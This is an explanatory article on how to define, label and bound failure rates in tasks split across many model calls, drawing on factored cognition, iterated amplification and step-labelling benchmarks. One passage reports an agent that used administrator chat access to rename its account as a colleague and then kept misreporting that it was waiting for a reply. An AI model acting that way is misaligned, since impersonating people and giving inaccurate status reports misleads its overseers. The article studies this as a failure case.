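# Defining and measuring failure rates in tasks split across many model calls

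## What a decomposed task is

A decomposed task is one split into parts that several language model calls, or several people, complete separately. A procedure then combines the results into one answer. People split tasks this way because the whole is too big for one model call or person, or because small parts are easier to check than one long answer. But each part is another place where something can go wrong, and the failure rate of the parts may differ from that of the whole task.

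A *subcall* is one call, to a model or a person, that handles one part of the task. A *node* is a subcall's place in the structure, together with its inputs, instruction and output. The nodes form a *task tree*, which runs from the original question (the root) down to the parts that are not split further (the leaves).

Suppose a health ministry wants to know which of 40 hospitals met a waiting-time target last month. The target is for 95% of emergency patients to see a doctor within four hours. The ministry puts the question to a model system with 42 nodes. A planning node reads the question and writes 40 smaller ones, one per hospital. Forty lookup nodes each read one hospital's monthly return and answer "met" or "missed". A combining node collects the answers and writes the list for the ministry. The planning and combining nodes both belong to the root question. The planning call starts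 work on that question and the combining call finishes it, so the root's output is whatever the combining node writes. The lookup nodes are the leaves.

### Splitting, solving and recombining

The hospital system has separate nodes for each kind of work: the planner splits the question, the lookups solve the parts, and the last node recombines the results. *Explicit v.s. Implicit Memory* (2025), which tests models on questions about a user's personal information, has the same three stages, called dividing, solving and merging. Its dividing prompt includes the instruction to put each subquestion on its own line and states that anything past the fifth line will not count. That limit is sensible for short questions about one person, but on the hospital question it would drop 35 hospitals before any lookup started, and the answer would be wrong even if every later node worked perfectly.

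A task can be split in stages. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote an initial list of subquestions, some of which referred to the answers of others. The model answered the subquestions that didn't refer to other answers, each in a fresh context (the text a model has before it when it writes). It then rewrote the remaining list with those answers filled in, and repeated these steps until it produced a stop signal. A final call answered the original question using the collected subquestions and their answers. The ministry would need this kind of loop if the target depended on the type of hospital, because it couldn't phrase the question about hospital 17 properly before knowing that hospital's type.

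Recombining the answers to subquestions often takes judgement, even though it looks clerical in the hospital case. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) works through a comparison of two designs for a public transit system, with subquestions about usefulness, cost and risk. Deciding how much cost a given benefit justifies is a value judgement, made entirely in the combining step. An auditor can check the hospital list against the returns but has no comparable reference for the transit verdict, so it is much harder to tell whether the combining node failed.

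### Chains, trees and graphs

*Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi et al., 2024) describes any such structure as a graph G = (V, E). Each node in V is a step towards solving the task, and an edge in E from x to y means that y depends on x. In a chain, each node depends on the one before it. A tree lets a node branch into several others, and a general graph also lets a node depend on several earlier ones.

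If one draws the hospital system by the flow of information, it is already a graph, since the combining node has 40 parents. If one draws it by questions and subquestions it is a tree, because each lookup serves exactly one larger question. Both drawings describe the same 42 calls, and the choice rarely matters until two branches share a node. Suppose a 43rd node looks up whether the clock starts at arrival or at first assessment, and all 40 lookups use its answer. One mistake there can spoil 40 answers together. In a pure tree each branch would look up the definition for itself, which costs 39 more calls but means that one bad lookup spoils one hospital. (Copies of the same model may of course all misread the definition in the same way.)

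Some agent systems record these dependencies. In *EffGen* (2026), a system for running small models as agents, the planner splits a sufficiently complex query into subtasks and links them in a directed acyclic graph, whose arrows never form a loop. Each subtask's record lists its prerequisites and the output it should produce. An engineer can at least use these records to see which answers an error in a shared subtask could have affected.

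"Tree" can also describe a search over alternatives. In Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method that Besta and colleagues survey, the branches are different attempts at the same problem. The model proposes several continuations, an evaluator scores them, and a search procedure selects which to extend, so one good branch may be enough. In the hospital tree, the branches are parts of the task, and the list is right only if the answers in every branch are right.

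### What a node can see

Shape matters less than context for telling the three main families of decomposed reasoning apart.

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out its steps before it answers, and all the steps share one growing context. By the time the model reaches hospital 17, that context contains the sixteen earlier answers and the working behind them. There is only one call, but the steps can still count as nodes of a chain because each takes earlier text as its input and produces text that later steps may use.

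Factored cognition is the other extreme. The term comes from *Factored Cognition*, a project in which the research non-profit Ought set out to solve hard problems with "small and mostly context-free contributions" from agents who do not know the big picture. The lookup node for hospital 17 would get one question and one monthly return, with no information about the other 39 hospitals. It could not copy a mistake from hospital 16, but it also could not detect that hospital 17 reports minutes while all the others report percentages.

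In agent pipelines, model calls can also take actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the software that builds the model's context, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks. Nodes in a pipeline query databases, edit files and send each other messages, so the input to a node includes whatever earlier nodes changed in the environment. The paper describes a run in a simulated software company where the agent needed a repository address from a colleague, Alex Turner. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Unlike a mistaken sentence in a chain of thought, which is only text, this mistake changed the environment, and the renamed account was still there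 when the run ended.

To test the benefits and drawbacks of isolation, Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the two pure forms and a hybrid, in which the model writes subquestions and answers in one shared context, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They also inserted mistakes into the written reasoning to see whether the final answer changed, and separately added misleading hints, such as a user's suggestion of an answer.

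| Method | What a step has in context | Accuracy | Final answer changed after inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy with misleading hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | The question and all earlier steps | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Hybrid | The same, laid out as subquestions and answers | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Factored | One subquestion | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

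Isolation lowered accuracy by about four points and made the model much harder to mislead. The middle column is the most relevant to failure rates. With chain of thought, the final answer usually stayed the same when the written steps contained mistakes, which suggests that the model often wasn't relying on those steps. If so, the written steps are a poor guide to where an error could affect the answer. The factored answer depended far more on its parts, so its tree is a better guide, but an error in one part is also more likely to make the answer wrong.

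The model in that experiment shares its base with Claude 1.3, which is very old, so the four-point gap may well have changed. Newer evidence also suggests that extra context can hurt. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models the same olympiad and science problems alone, next to a second unrelated problem, or after a long Shakespeare passage, and found that the added material shortened their reasoning. A lookup node with 39 irrelevant hospitals in its context is in roughly the same situation.

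### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of fault-tolerant computers long ago separated three things that everyday speech calls "error": a cause, a wrong state and a bad result. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as the event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service, an *error* as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* as the judged or supposed cause of an error.

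Suppose the return from hospital 17 has two columns, one for all emergency patients and one for the seriously ill only, and the instruction to the lookup nodes does not specify which to use. That omission is a fault, which lies dormant at the 39 hospitals whose returns have a single column. At hospital 17 the lookup node reads the wrong column and records "met" instead of "missed", which is an error. The combining node copies the error, and the system fails when the ministry receives a list that wrongly includes hospital 17.

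The same mistake can be a fault, an error or a failure, depending on which part of the system is being described. The lookup node failed when it passed on "met", because that output violated its specification. For the combining node, that wrong input is an external fault. For the system as a whole, it is still only an error, because nothing has reached the ministry. Avižienis and colleagues describe this chain, in which one component's failure becomes a fault for the next. A "failure rate" therefore means little unless it is clear which component or system is failing. Here the combining node's output follows correctly from a wrong input, so it is an *inherited error*.

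Many errors never cause a failure. If a node reads 96% from the wrong column when the right one gives 97%, it still correctly answers "met". In other cases, a redundant check may catch the error, or a later step may overwrite it. The ministry can also get a useless list even though every node followed its instruction, because it meant the whole year and the question covered only last month. Avižienis and colleagues count that as a failure too, caused by an inadequate specification, but scoring against the written question will miss it.

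An agent's specification needs to cover more than whether the list is correct. Wang and colleagues include the outcome, the actions the agent may take, the conditions that must stay true throughout, and a budget. A hospital agent that returns a perfect list after overwriting a patient register has completed its task but violated its specification. An agent that sends a malformed database query, reads the error message and fixes the query has recovered from an error.

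### Why alignment researchers cared about the rate

Much of the early theory of decomposed tasks comes from AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their users want. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which dates from 2016, describes the idealised version. A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", was Christiano's best attempt to state precisely what a person would conclude with almost unlimited help.

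If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of questions never ends and nobody does any work, as one commenter on the post pointed out. Christiano agreed with another commenter that HCH has no unique answer unless the recursion eventually stops. In a working tree, each Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions.

Nobody can run that tree at full size, so iterated amplification aims to train a model to behave as the tree would. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a human H takes a question, asks the current model X a subquestion, gets an answer, repeats this a fixed number of times and then answers the original question. They call this combination of H and X Amplify^H(X). Supervised learning then trains X to predict the combination's answers, and the next round starts with the improved X. Each round performs only one level of splitting, but X has already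 learned from the earlier rounds, so if all goes well it ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. The finished model does not run the tree and may solve the task in quite a different way.

The scheme appealed to people concerned with safety because humans can judge small steps, even though they cannot demonstrate or judge the very largest tasks. According to Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, each copy makes each individual decision as a human assistant would, so one can hope that the combined system stays aligned. I think this inference from the nodes to the tree is the proposal's weak point.

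 It holds only if nodes almost never fail, or if their failures do not travel upwards.

These trees can be very large. A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* asked what a ten-level tree could achieve if each person had one day and could send ten queries to the level below. Christiano very tentatively guessed that it might take someone from no calculus to general relativity. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes. If each node fails one time in a million, an average of about 1,100 will fail per run. The agenda therefore came to include *reliability amplification*, which uses several copies of an agent to make each decision less likely to fail.

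Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of the problem in their experiments, which used five algorithmic puzzles and a hard-coded program in place of the human. One puzzle is to find where an element ends up after k applications of a permutation σ, and the program splits it by the rule σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). An answer at one depth requires several correct answers from the depth below, so the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each new depth than X had been at the previous one. X was also less accurate than the system it was learning to imitate. These losses did not keep growing, and training solved all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than training on the true answers. But the splits were exact, and the most basic questions always got correct answers. The experiments did not test whether people can split messy real questions that well.

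A failure rate also depends on which failures count. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) includes a comment in which Christiano says that iterated amplification aims to prevent intentional catastrophic actions and does not really aim to prevent catastrophic mistakes. A lookup node that misreads a column has made a mistake, whereas a node that works against the ministry might choose the wrong answer that the combining node is most likely to accept. An answer key for the 40 hospitals can be used to measure how often answers are wrong, but a low error rate on ordinary questions is little evidence of how often a node would work against the ministry.

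## What counts as a failure at one node, and how to estimate its rate

To estimate its node failure rate ε, the ministry needs an answer key for the 40 hospitals and rules for how to count a node that works properly on a wrong input, or one that returns a blank. The choice of rules can change ε severalfold, and researchers who publish error rates for reasoning steps use different rules.

### Local and inherited errors

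Suppose the system checks each hospital with a chain of three nodes. Node 1 picks the right column of the return, node 2 adds up the weekly counts in it, and node 3 turns the totals into a percentage. Each node has a 10% chance of making a mistake when its input is correct, and a wrong input always leads to a wrong output. These are the expected counts over 1,000 runs:

| Node | Correct inputs | New errors | All wrong outputs | New errors per correct input | Wrong outputs per run |
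| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 900 | 90 | 190 | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 810 | 81 | 271 | 10% | 27.1% |

A *local error* is a node's own mistake, and ε is the rate of such mistakes on correct inputs. In this example, ε is 10% at every node. If one counts every wrong output instead, node 3 looks almost three times as unreliable as node 1, although their local error rates are the same, and the average error rate over the chain rises to 18.7%. Multiplying three accuracies of 81.3% then predicts that 54% of runs succeed. The actual figure is 73%, and the prediction is too low because it counts inherited errors more than once.

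Published labels follow several conventions. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls local errors "native" (the step contains a miscalculation or contradicts its premises) and inherited errors "accumulation" errors (the step is valid but at least one premise is wrong). *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels only the first error in a mathematical solution, because later steps can be hard to mark as either right or wrong. An example is correct algebra on x = 2 when that value is itself a mistake. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) marks every step that derives from an earlier mistake as wrong, as a strict olympiad examiner would. By that rule, 780 of its 1,860 steps (42%) are incorrect, but this rate includes inherited errors and so does not estimate ε.

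First-error labels are enough to estimate ε in a chain. The estimate is the number of runs that contain an error divided by the total number of steps up to and including each run's first error, counting all steps in runs without one. In the hospital chain, the estimate is 271 / (1,000 + 900 + 810), or 10%.

The strict rule can also mislead people about why runs fail. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 8,509 actions by tool-using agents. After a mistake, they marked every dependent action as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. In failed runs on two sets of search questions, more than 60% of actions were wrong by this rule, and they infer that runs fail through accumulated local mistakes rather than a single bad action. The labels can't support that inference, because under this rule one early mistake can cause all the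 later actions to be marked wrong. The weakest agent also had a fairly high share of correct actions because it gave up early on hard tasks.

Counting inherited errors is still useful for some purposes. When Fan and colleagues used step labels to help pick the best of eight attempts at a task, two of the three judge models picked better when the labels included inherited errors.

### Wrong, unusable or missing

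A lookup node can return "met" when the answer is "missed", put the right answer in a paragraph that the combining node can't parse, or return nothing. These failures need separate counts. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions, reports 774 errors for one setting of Claude Opus 5.5. Of these, 500 were empty refusals, which are easy to detect, but a single error rate would not distinguish them from the other errors.

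Suppose that out of 1,000 lookups, 20 come back empty, 10 are unreadable and 5 are wrong. Without retries, ε is 3.5%. If the system retries each empty or unreadable reply until it gets a readable one, and the retries are no less accurate than the other readable replies, ε falls to 5 in 970, or about 0.5%. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, found that badly formatted replies often went with confused reasoning, so they discarded those replies instead of repairing them. A program that repairs the format may let a wrong answer through undetected.

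Some outputs are neither right nor wrong. For example, an agent that opens a valid link and finds the page missing has made no progress, but also no mistake. Fan and colleagues labelled such steps neutral, and found that models had more trouble recognising them than either good or bad steps. A neutral step counts towards ε only if the node's instruction required progress.

Exact matching works when a node has few acceptable answers, such as "met" or "missed". But the planning node could phrase its 40 questions in thousands of acceptable ways, and exact matching would reject nearly all of them. Conversely, a correct output may come from a method the task was meant to exclude. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a model that solves an analysis problem by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval to close in on the number. Every step is correct, but the solution uses none of the analysis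 the question was meant to test. This counts as a failure only if the specification covers the method.

### How large a step is

If ten nodes each fail independently 1% of the time, and any failure is fatal, a single node that does all ten jobs equally well fails 9.6% of the time. Its ε is almost ten times as large, even though the work and the model are the same.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) varied step size directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then sent some words each turn and asked for the running total of their numbers. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words in one turn at the required 80% accuracy. That is a failure rate of up to 20% per turn, or about 0.01% per word if spread evenly across the words. Both figures describe the same behaviour, and a paper could report either as "the step error rate".

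Merging steps can also make each one harder. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on a single word, but without written reasoning it could not handle more than six words in a turn at 80% accuracy. A constant 97% accuracy per word would have been enough for seven. Splitting adds work too, because nodes must pass information on. In Meyerson and colleagues' experiment on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, each call had to write out the new position of all the disks as well as its move, whereas one long call would only have needed to list the moves.

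A chain of thought has no steps fixed in advance, so researchers usually cut the text at blank lines. Some models use blank lines often and others rarely, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-paragraph every solution before the experts saw it. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Jury* that blank lines can fall in the middle of code or a derivation, and that a model asked to mark the boundaries puts them in different places each time. They settled for splitting only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence. When blank lines define the steps, a difference between two models' error rates per step may partly reflect a difference in formatting. Measuring errors per problem, or per fixed unit of work such as one word in Sinha and colleagues' task, avoids this.

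### Where the labels come from

The cleanest way to measure ε is to give a node correct inputs and compare its output with a known answer. In the Towers of Hanoi, a fixed strategy determines every position in advance, so Meyerson and colleagues calibrated their million-step experiment by testing randomly chosen steps without running the earlier ones. This method requires a separate source of correct answers, which people often lack for the tasks they most want to delegate. The test inputs also have to resemble those the node will receive in use.

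Replay extends the method to nodes deep inside a run. An engineer saves the state just before a node, corrects any errors in it, and calls the node repeatedly. Sinha and colleagues did this with the running totals, replacing a model's earlier answers with correct ones or with a chosen share of wrong ones. For models that did not reason in writing, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. "Correct inputs" must therefore cover everything in the context, not only the number the node needs. For an agent, they also include the environment. If the agent has overwritten a file by mistake, someone must restore it before the replay.

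A cheaper approach judges a step by the final answers it leads to. The researcher has a model continue from the step several times and labels the step correct if enough continuations reach the right answer. But a continuation may reach it by fixing an error in the step, so a wrong step can be labeled correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a second model to look for such repairs and relabel the steps. In Zheng and colleagues' data, experts found errors in many solutions that had the right final answer, from 3.5% of those to grade-school problems to 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level set.

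Human labels avoid that problem but are slow to produce, and experts disagree about them. Pandit and colleagues' labels took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step with reviews. Zheng and colleagues required three experts to agree on the location of the first error, added a fourth and fifth if necessary, and discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. Among the faulty solutions they kept from the hardest set, the first three experts agreed only 47.8% of the time. Discarding the disputed solutions makes the labels more reliable but removes the steps that are hardest to judge, so a judge's error rate measured on the remaining steps is probably too low.

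Agents' actions are no easier to judge. Fan and colleagues' annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps after seeing labels from three models. A separate group labelled 100 of the runs without that help and matched the final labels on 84.1% of steps. Agreement was higher in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), but an annotator had already removed uninformative actions, such as clicks on empty parts of the screen. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that automated checkers consistently agreed with people less about how an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded.

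Raw agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare. In one test in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a model judge agreed with a human on 77 of 100 cases, but the human had passed 90 of them, so a judge that passed every case would have agreed on 90. Cohen's κ, which corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1, was only 0.142.

Formal checkers remove the disagreement where they apply. *LinAlg-Bench* (2026) uses SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, to certify the answers to matrix problems, and a model judge to trace each failed solution to its first wrong value. Proof assistants such as Lean can check an argument line by line, but a person or model must first translate the prose into formal language. If the translation changes the claim, the checker certifies a different claim from the one in the node's output.

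### Judging arguments one step at a time

Many nodes have no answer key and no formal checker, only readers who must decide whether a conclusion follows. Ought tested how well people do this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a true or false claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% confident of which it was. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument.

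Each judge saw one step, without the review, and estimated the probability that its conclusion was true given the evidence shown. For the top step, judges had to assume that all the subclaims were true, so they were judging local correctness. Ought collected at least four judgments per step, took a chosen percentile of them, and passed the step if the result was above a threshold. The whole claim failed if any step failed.

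| Depth | What judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | Subclaims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Without evidence, the judges performed at chance. Their median probability was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. The 55% in the table comes from the judges rejecting almost every claim. Evidence helped at both depths, but the experiment can't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1, the comparison that mattered most for factored cognition.

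The gains also depend heavily on the percentile and threshold, which Ought chose for each depth after seeing the data. At depth 2, the chosen setting used the probability given by roughly the most sceptical judge of each step and passed the step if that probability was above 23%. With the median judge and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell back to 55%.

The participants disagreed widely about the same steps, and on average they leaned towards "true" even for claims that the experts had written to be false. Some of this was due to the steps themselves. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did. Judges also overlooked that part of a claim had no evidence, which contributed to their accepting eight of the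 nine false claims they accepted under one setting.

A strict rule over several steps magnifies such mistakes. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, independently, an argument with 4.2 steps (the average at depth 2) fails more than a third of the time even when every step is sound. Ought lists other weaknesses in the experiment: its own staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and some judges at depth 2 had more text to read than those at depth 1. The experiment is weak evidence of how well careful judges might do on well-written steps, but it does show that small steps are not always easy to judge.

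### How well models label steps

Models now do most step labelling, because most projects can't spend 16 minutes of expert time on each step. The best models are fairly accurate. On Hard2Verify, which uses steps from strong models' attempts at recent olympiad problems, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, the average of its accuracy on correct steps and on wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy in finding the first error was 70.6%. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models on labelling agents' actions. The best labelled 81.6% of steps correctly and found the first error, or correctly reported none, in 65.8% of runs.

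Weaker judges err mostly by accepting wrong steps. Further down Pandit and colleagues' ranking, the share of wrong steps a model catches falls towards zero, while the share of correct steps it accepts rises towards one. The weakest judges pass nearly everything, so an ε based on their labels would be close to zero whatever the true failure rate was.

Newer models have not clearly solved this. When Wang, Singh and colleagues repeated the Hard2Verify test with GPT-5.4, it scored 85.3, against 85.8 for GPT-5, on a related measure that penalises a judge for being good at only one of the two jobs. With their own prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 62.5% of the wrong steps. Combining the findings of three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave better results than Opus 4.6 at 8 to 16% of the cost.

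Inherited errors are much harder for models to recognise than local ones. Mukherjee and colleagues asked models to sort the steps of failed solutions to grade-school problems into correct steps, local errors and inherited errors. For each step, the models saw either all the earlier steps or only the premises it depended on, which they first had to identify.

| Model | Context | Correct steps labelled correctly | Local errors | Inherited errors |
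| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | All earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

When the judge saw only the premises, a simple rule classified an error as inherited if the step looked valid but one of its premises was wrong. Both models are old, and the reference labels came from another model; the researchers checked 71 of them by hand and found problems in 5. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that a judge should see what a step depends on and little else. This is easier in a task tree than in a chain of thought, because the tree already records the inputs to each node.

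A stricter checking procedure misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a model that judged whole proofs caught eight of ten invalid ones, while an agent that checked each step rejected all ten but also failed to verify three valid proofs. Judges also differ in strictness even with the same instructions, and measuring the rate with only one judge would not reveal this. When three models in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* looked for shortcuts in the same 300 solutions, two each flagged about 26% and the third flagged 46%.

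### Bounding a rare error

Suppose a lookup node gets 10,000 independent test questions right, with a perfect answer key. Its ε need not be zero. If the true rate is ε, the chance of seeing no errors in n tries is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

ε ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no errors in 10,000 samples, the bound on ε is 0.0003. If a task needs 1,000 nodes to all succeed and they fail independently at that rate, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. A single error in the sample would raise the bound to about 0.00047 and the task's possible failure rate to 38%.

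To show that the 1,000-node task fails at most 1% of the time, the ministry would need about 300,000 tests without an error. That is feasible for a short lookup with a computed answer key. For open-ended work, the labels will have to come from models, because experts working at Hard2Verify's rate would need about 2,700 hours to label even 10,000 steps.

### Correcting for a fallible judge

Suppose the ministry has a model judge that catches 90% of real errors (its *sensitivity*, Se) and passes 99% of correct outputs (its *specificity*, Sp). The node's true failure rate is 0.1%. Among 100,000 outputs there are 100 errors, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 correct outputs, which is 999 false alarms. The measured failure rate is 1,089 in 100,000, or about 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. In general, the measured rate r is

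r = Se × ε + (1 − Sp) × (1 − ε)

and solving for ε gives

ε = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.001, the true rate. The correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in Se and Sp, which must be estimated from human-labelled outputs. The paper estimates accuracy instead of failure, so its "sensitivity" is the chance of accepting a correct answer. Anyone who uses its formulas for ε has to swap sensitivity and specificity.

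The correction is much less helpful for rare errors than the exact arithmetic suggests. Suppose the ministry estimates the false-alarm rate from 1,000 outputs known to be correct, and the judge flags ten. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. A rate of 0.5% gives a corrected ε of about 0.7%, but a rate of 1.8% makes it negative. Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies that, even with unlimited judge labels, the ministry would need about 140,000 human-labelled correct outputs to estimate ε with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, so it might as well use human labels to measure ε directly.

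It is usually better to have people check everything the judge flags. In the example, they would review 1,089 outputs, find 90 real errors, and divide by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 to estimate 100 errors in total. The review removes the false alarms, and a small percentage error in the estimated sensitivity causes only about the same percentage error in ε.

That leaves the errors the judge misses. In one setting described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), automated checks on a deployed transaction agent reported no defects, although the judge recognised only about a fifth of known defect patterns. If a judge catches one error in five and flags none of 10,000 outputs, the upper bound on ε is 0.15% rather than 0.03%, and the 1,000-node task could fail up to 78% of the time. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp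 − 1 is small, as it is for a judge that passes nearly everything.

The judge's sensitivity has to be measured on natural errors made by the model under test. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models did better on planted errors than on natural ones, so planting mistakes in correct work and counting how many the judge finds, though convenient, will overestimate sensitivity and make the corrected ε too low. Sensitivity can also change with the model under test. Pandit and colleagues' judges caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4 more easily than those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a judge calibrated on one would give a biased rate for the other.

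### Why steps from one run are not independent samples

All these bounds assume independent samples. Steps from the same run share a question, an instruction and often a context, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the planner misstates the target, all 40 lookups may fail. Similarly, 1,000 correct lookups after one good plan provide almost no evidence about how often the planner writes a bad one.

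Suppose the 10,000 clean samples came from ten runs of 1,000 nodes each. If one run in ten contains a misread instruction that spoils many of its nodes, the chance of seeing ten clean runs is still 35%. Ten clean runs bound the failure rate per run at about 26%, the same figure as before, but without assuming that the nodes are independent. That assumption matters when extrapolating to tasks of a different length. If the nodes are independent, the failure rate for a task of 100 nodes is at most 3%, but if failures usually start with a misread instruction, the shorter task could fail nearly as often as the long one.

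A standard adjustment from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of the loss. If each run contributes m steps and the correlation between two steps of a run is ρ, the effective sample size is about the total number of steps divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Hard2Verify has 1,860 steps, an average of 9.3 per solution. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 530 independent steps.

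The best remedy is to sample one node from each of many separate runs. When that requires too many runs, the alternative is to resample whole runs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does the equivalent for comments on scientific papers. It draws 82 papers at random with replacement, includes all of their comment pairs, redraws the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the uncertainty in each, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction. It repeats this 10,000 times to get a confidence interval. Resampling can't help when the data contain no errors, because every new sample has no errors either and the interval shrinks to zero. The upper bound on the failure rate then has to be calculated from the number of independent runs.

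## How node failures combine into failure of the whole tree

The list of hospitals is exact only if all 42 nodes work (one planner, 40 lookups and one combining node). If each node fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 42 work is 0.99⁴², or about 66%. The ministry would therefore get a wrong list about one month in three.

This is the *product law*. For n nodes that must all succeed and that fail independently,

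P(success) = (1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − εₙ)

If each of n steps fails independently with probability ε, and all must succeed, the whole succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Sellers and critics of agent pipelines often quote this formula. Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) use it in *GraphFlow*, a paper about their company's workflow software, to calculate that ten steps with 90% reliability each would all succeed only 35% of the time, and that reaching 90% overall would require about 99% reliability at each step. They add that real workflows rarely fit the formula, because one outage can make several steps fail and a retry or a person can correct a failed step. In their year-long pilot at three clinical sites, 97% of 8,728 runs completed. The failures they observed came from connections to outside systems, so a single failure rate for every step would have described them poorly.

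### Without independence

The product law is a special case of the chain rule of probability, which holds whether or not the nodes are independent:

P(all succeed) = P(1 succeeds) × P(2 succeeds | 1 succeeded) × P(3 succeeds | 1 and 2 succeeded) × …

The probability that all n steps succeed is the product of each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to questions that need a series of lookups, each using the previous answer. If each step's conditional probability of success is at least 1 − ε, the product is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, even if the steps are not independent.

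Each factor in the product applies to a run in which nothing has gone wrong yet, so the chance of an error-free run doesn't change if one error makes the next more likely. That effect matters only when the specification tolerates some errors or the system can recover from them. Wang and colleagues treat the product law as only a baseline, because recovery allows success after an error and dependence can make the true figure much higher or lower.

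The factors are also hard to measure, because testing nodes one at a time gives an average over easy and hard inputs. Suppose half of all months have tidy returns, on which no node fails, and half have messy ones, on which each node fails 2% of the time. The average ε is still 1%, but the list is right in 71% of months instead of 66%, because the errors cluster in the messy months.

When nobody knows how the errors depend on each other, the *union bound* still gives a limit:

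P(at least one node fails) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

Adding the nodes' failure rates counts a run with two failures twice, so the sum is an upper bound on the whole task's failure rate. For the hospital list, that bound is 42%. The list also fails at least as often as its worst node, which fails 1% of the time. The whole-task rate would be that low only if all 42 nodes failed in the same months. If failures are independent, the rate is 34%, close to the top of the range. So when a task needs every part, clustered errors usually make it fail less often than the product law predicts.

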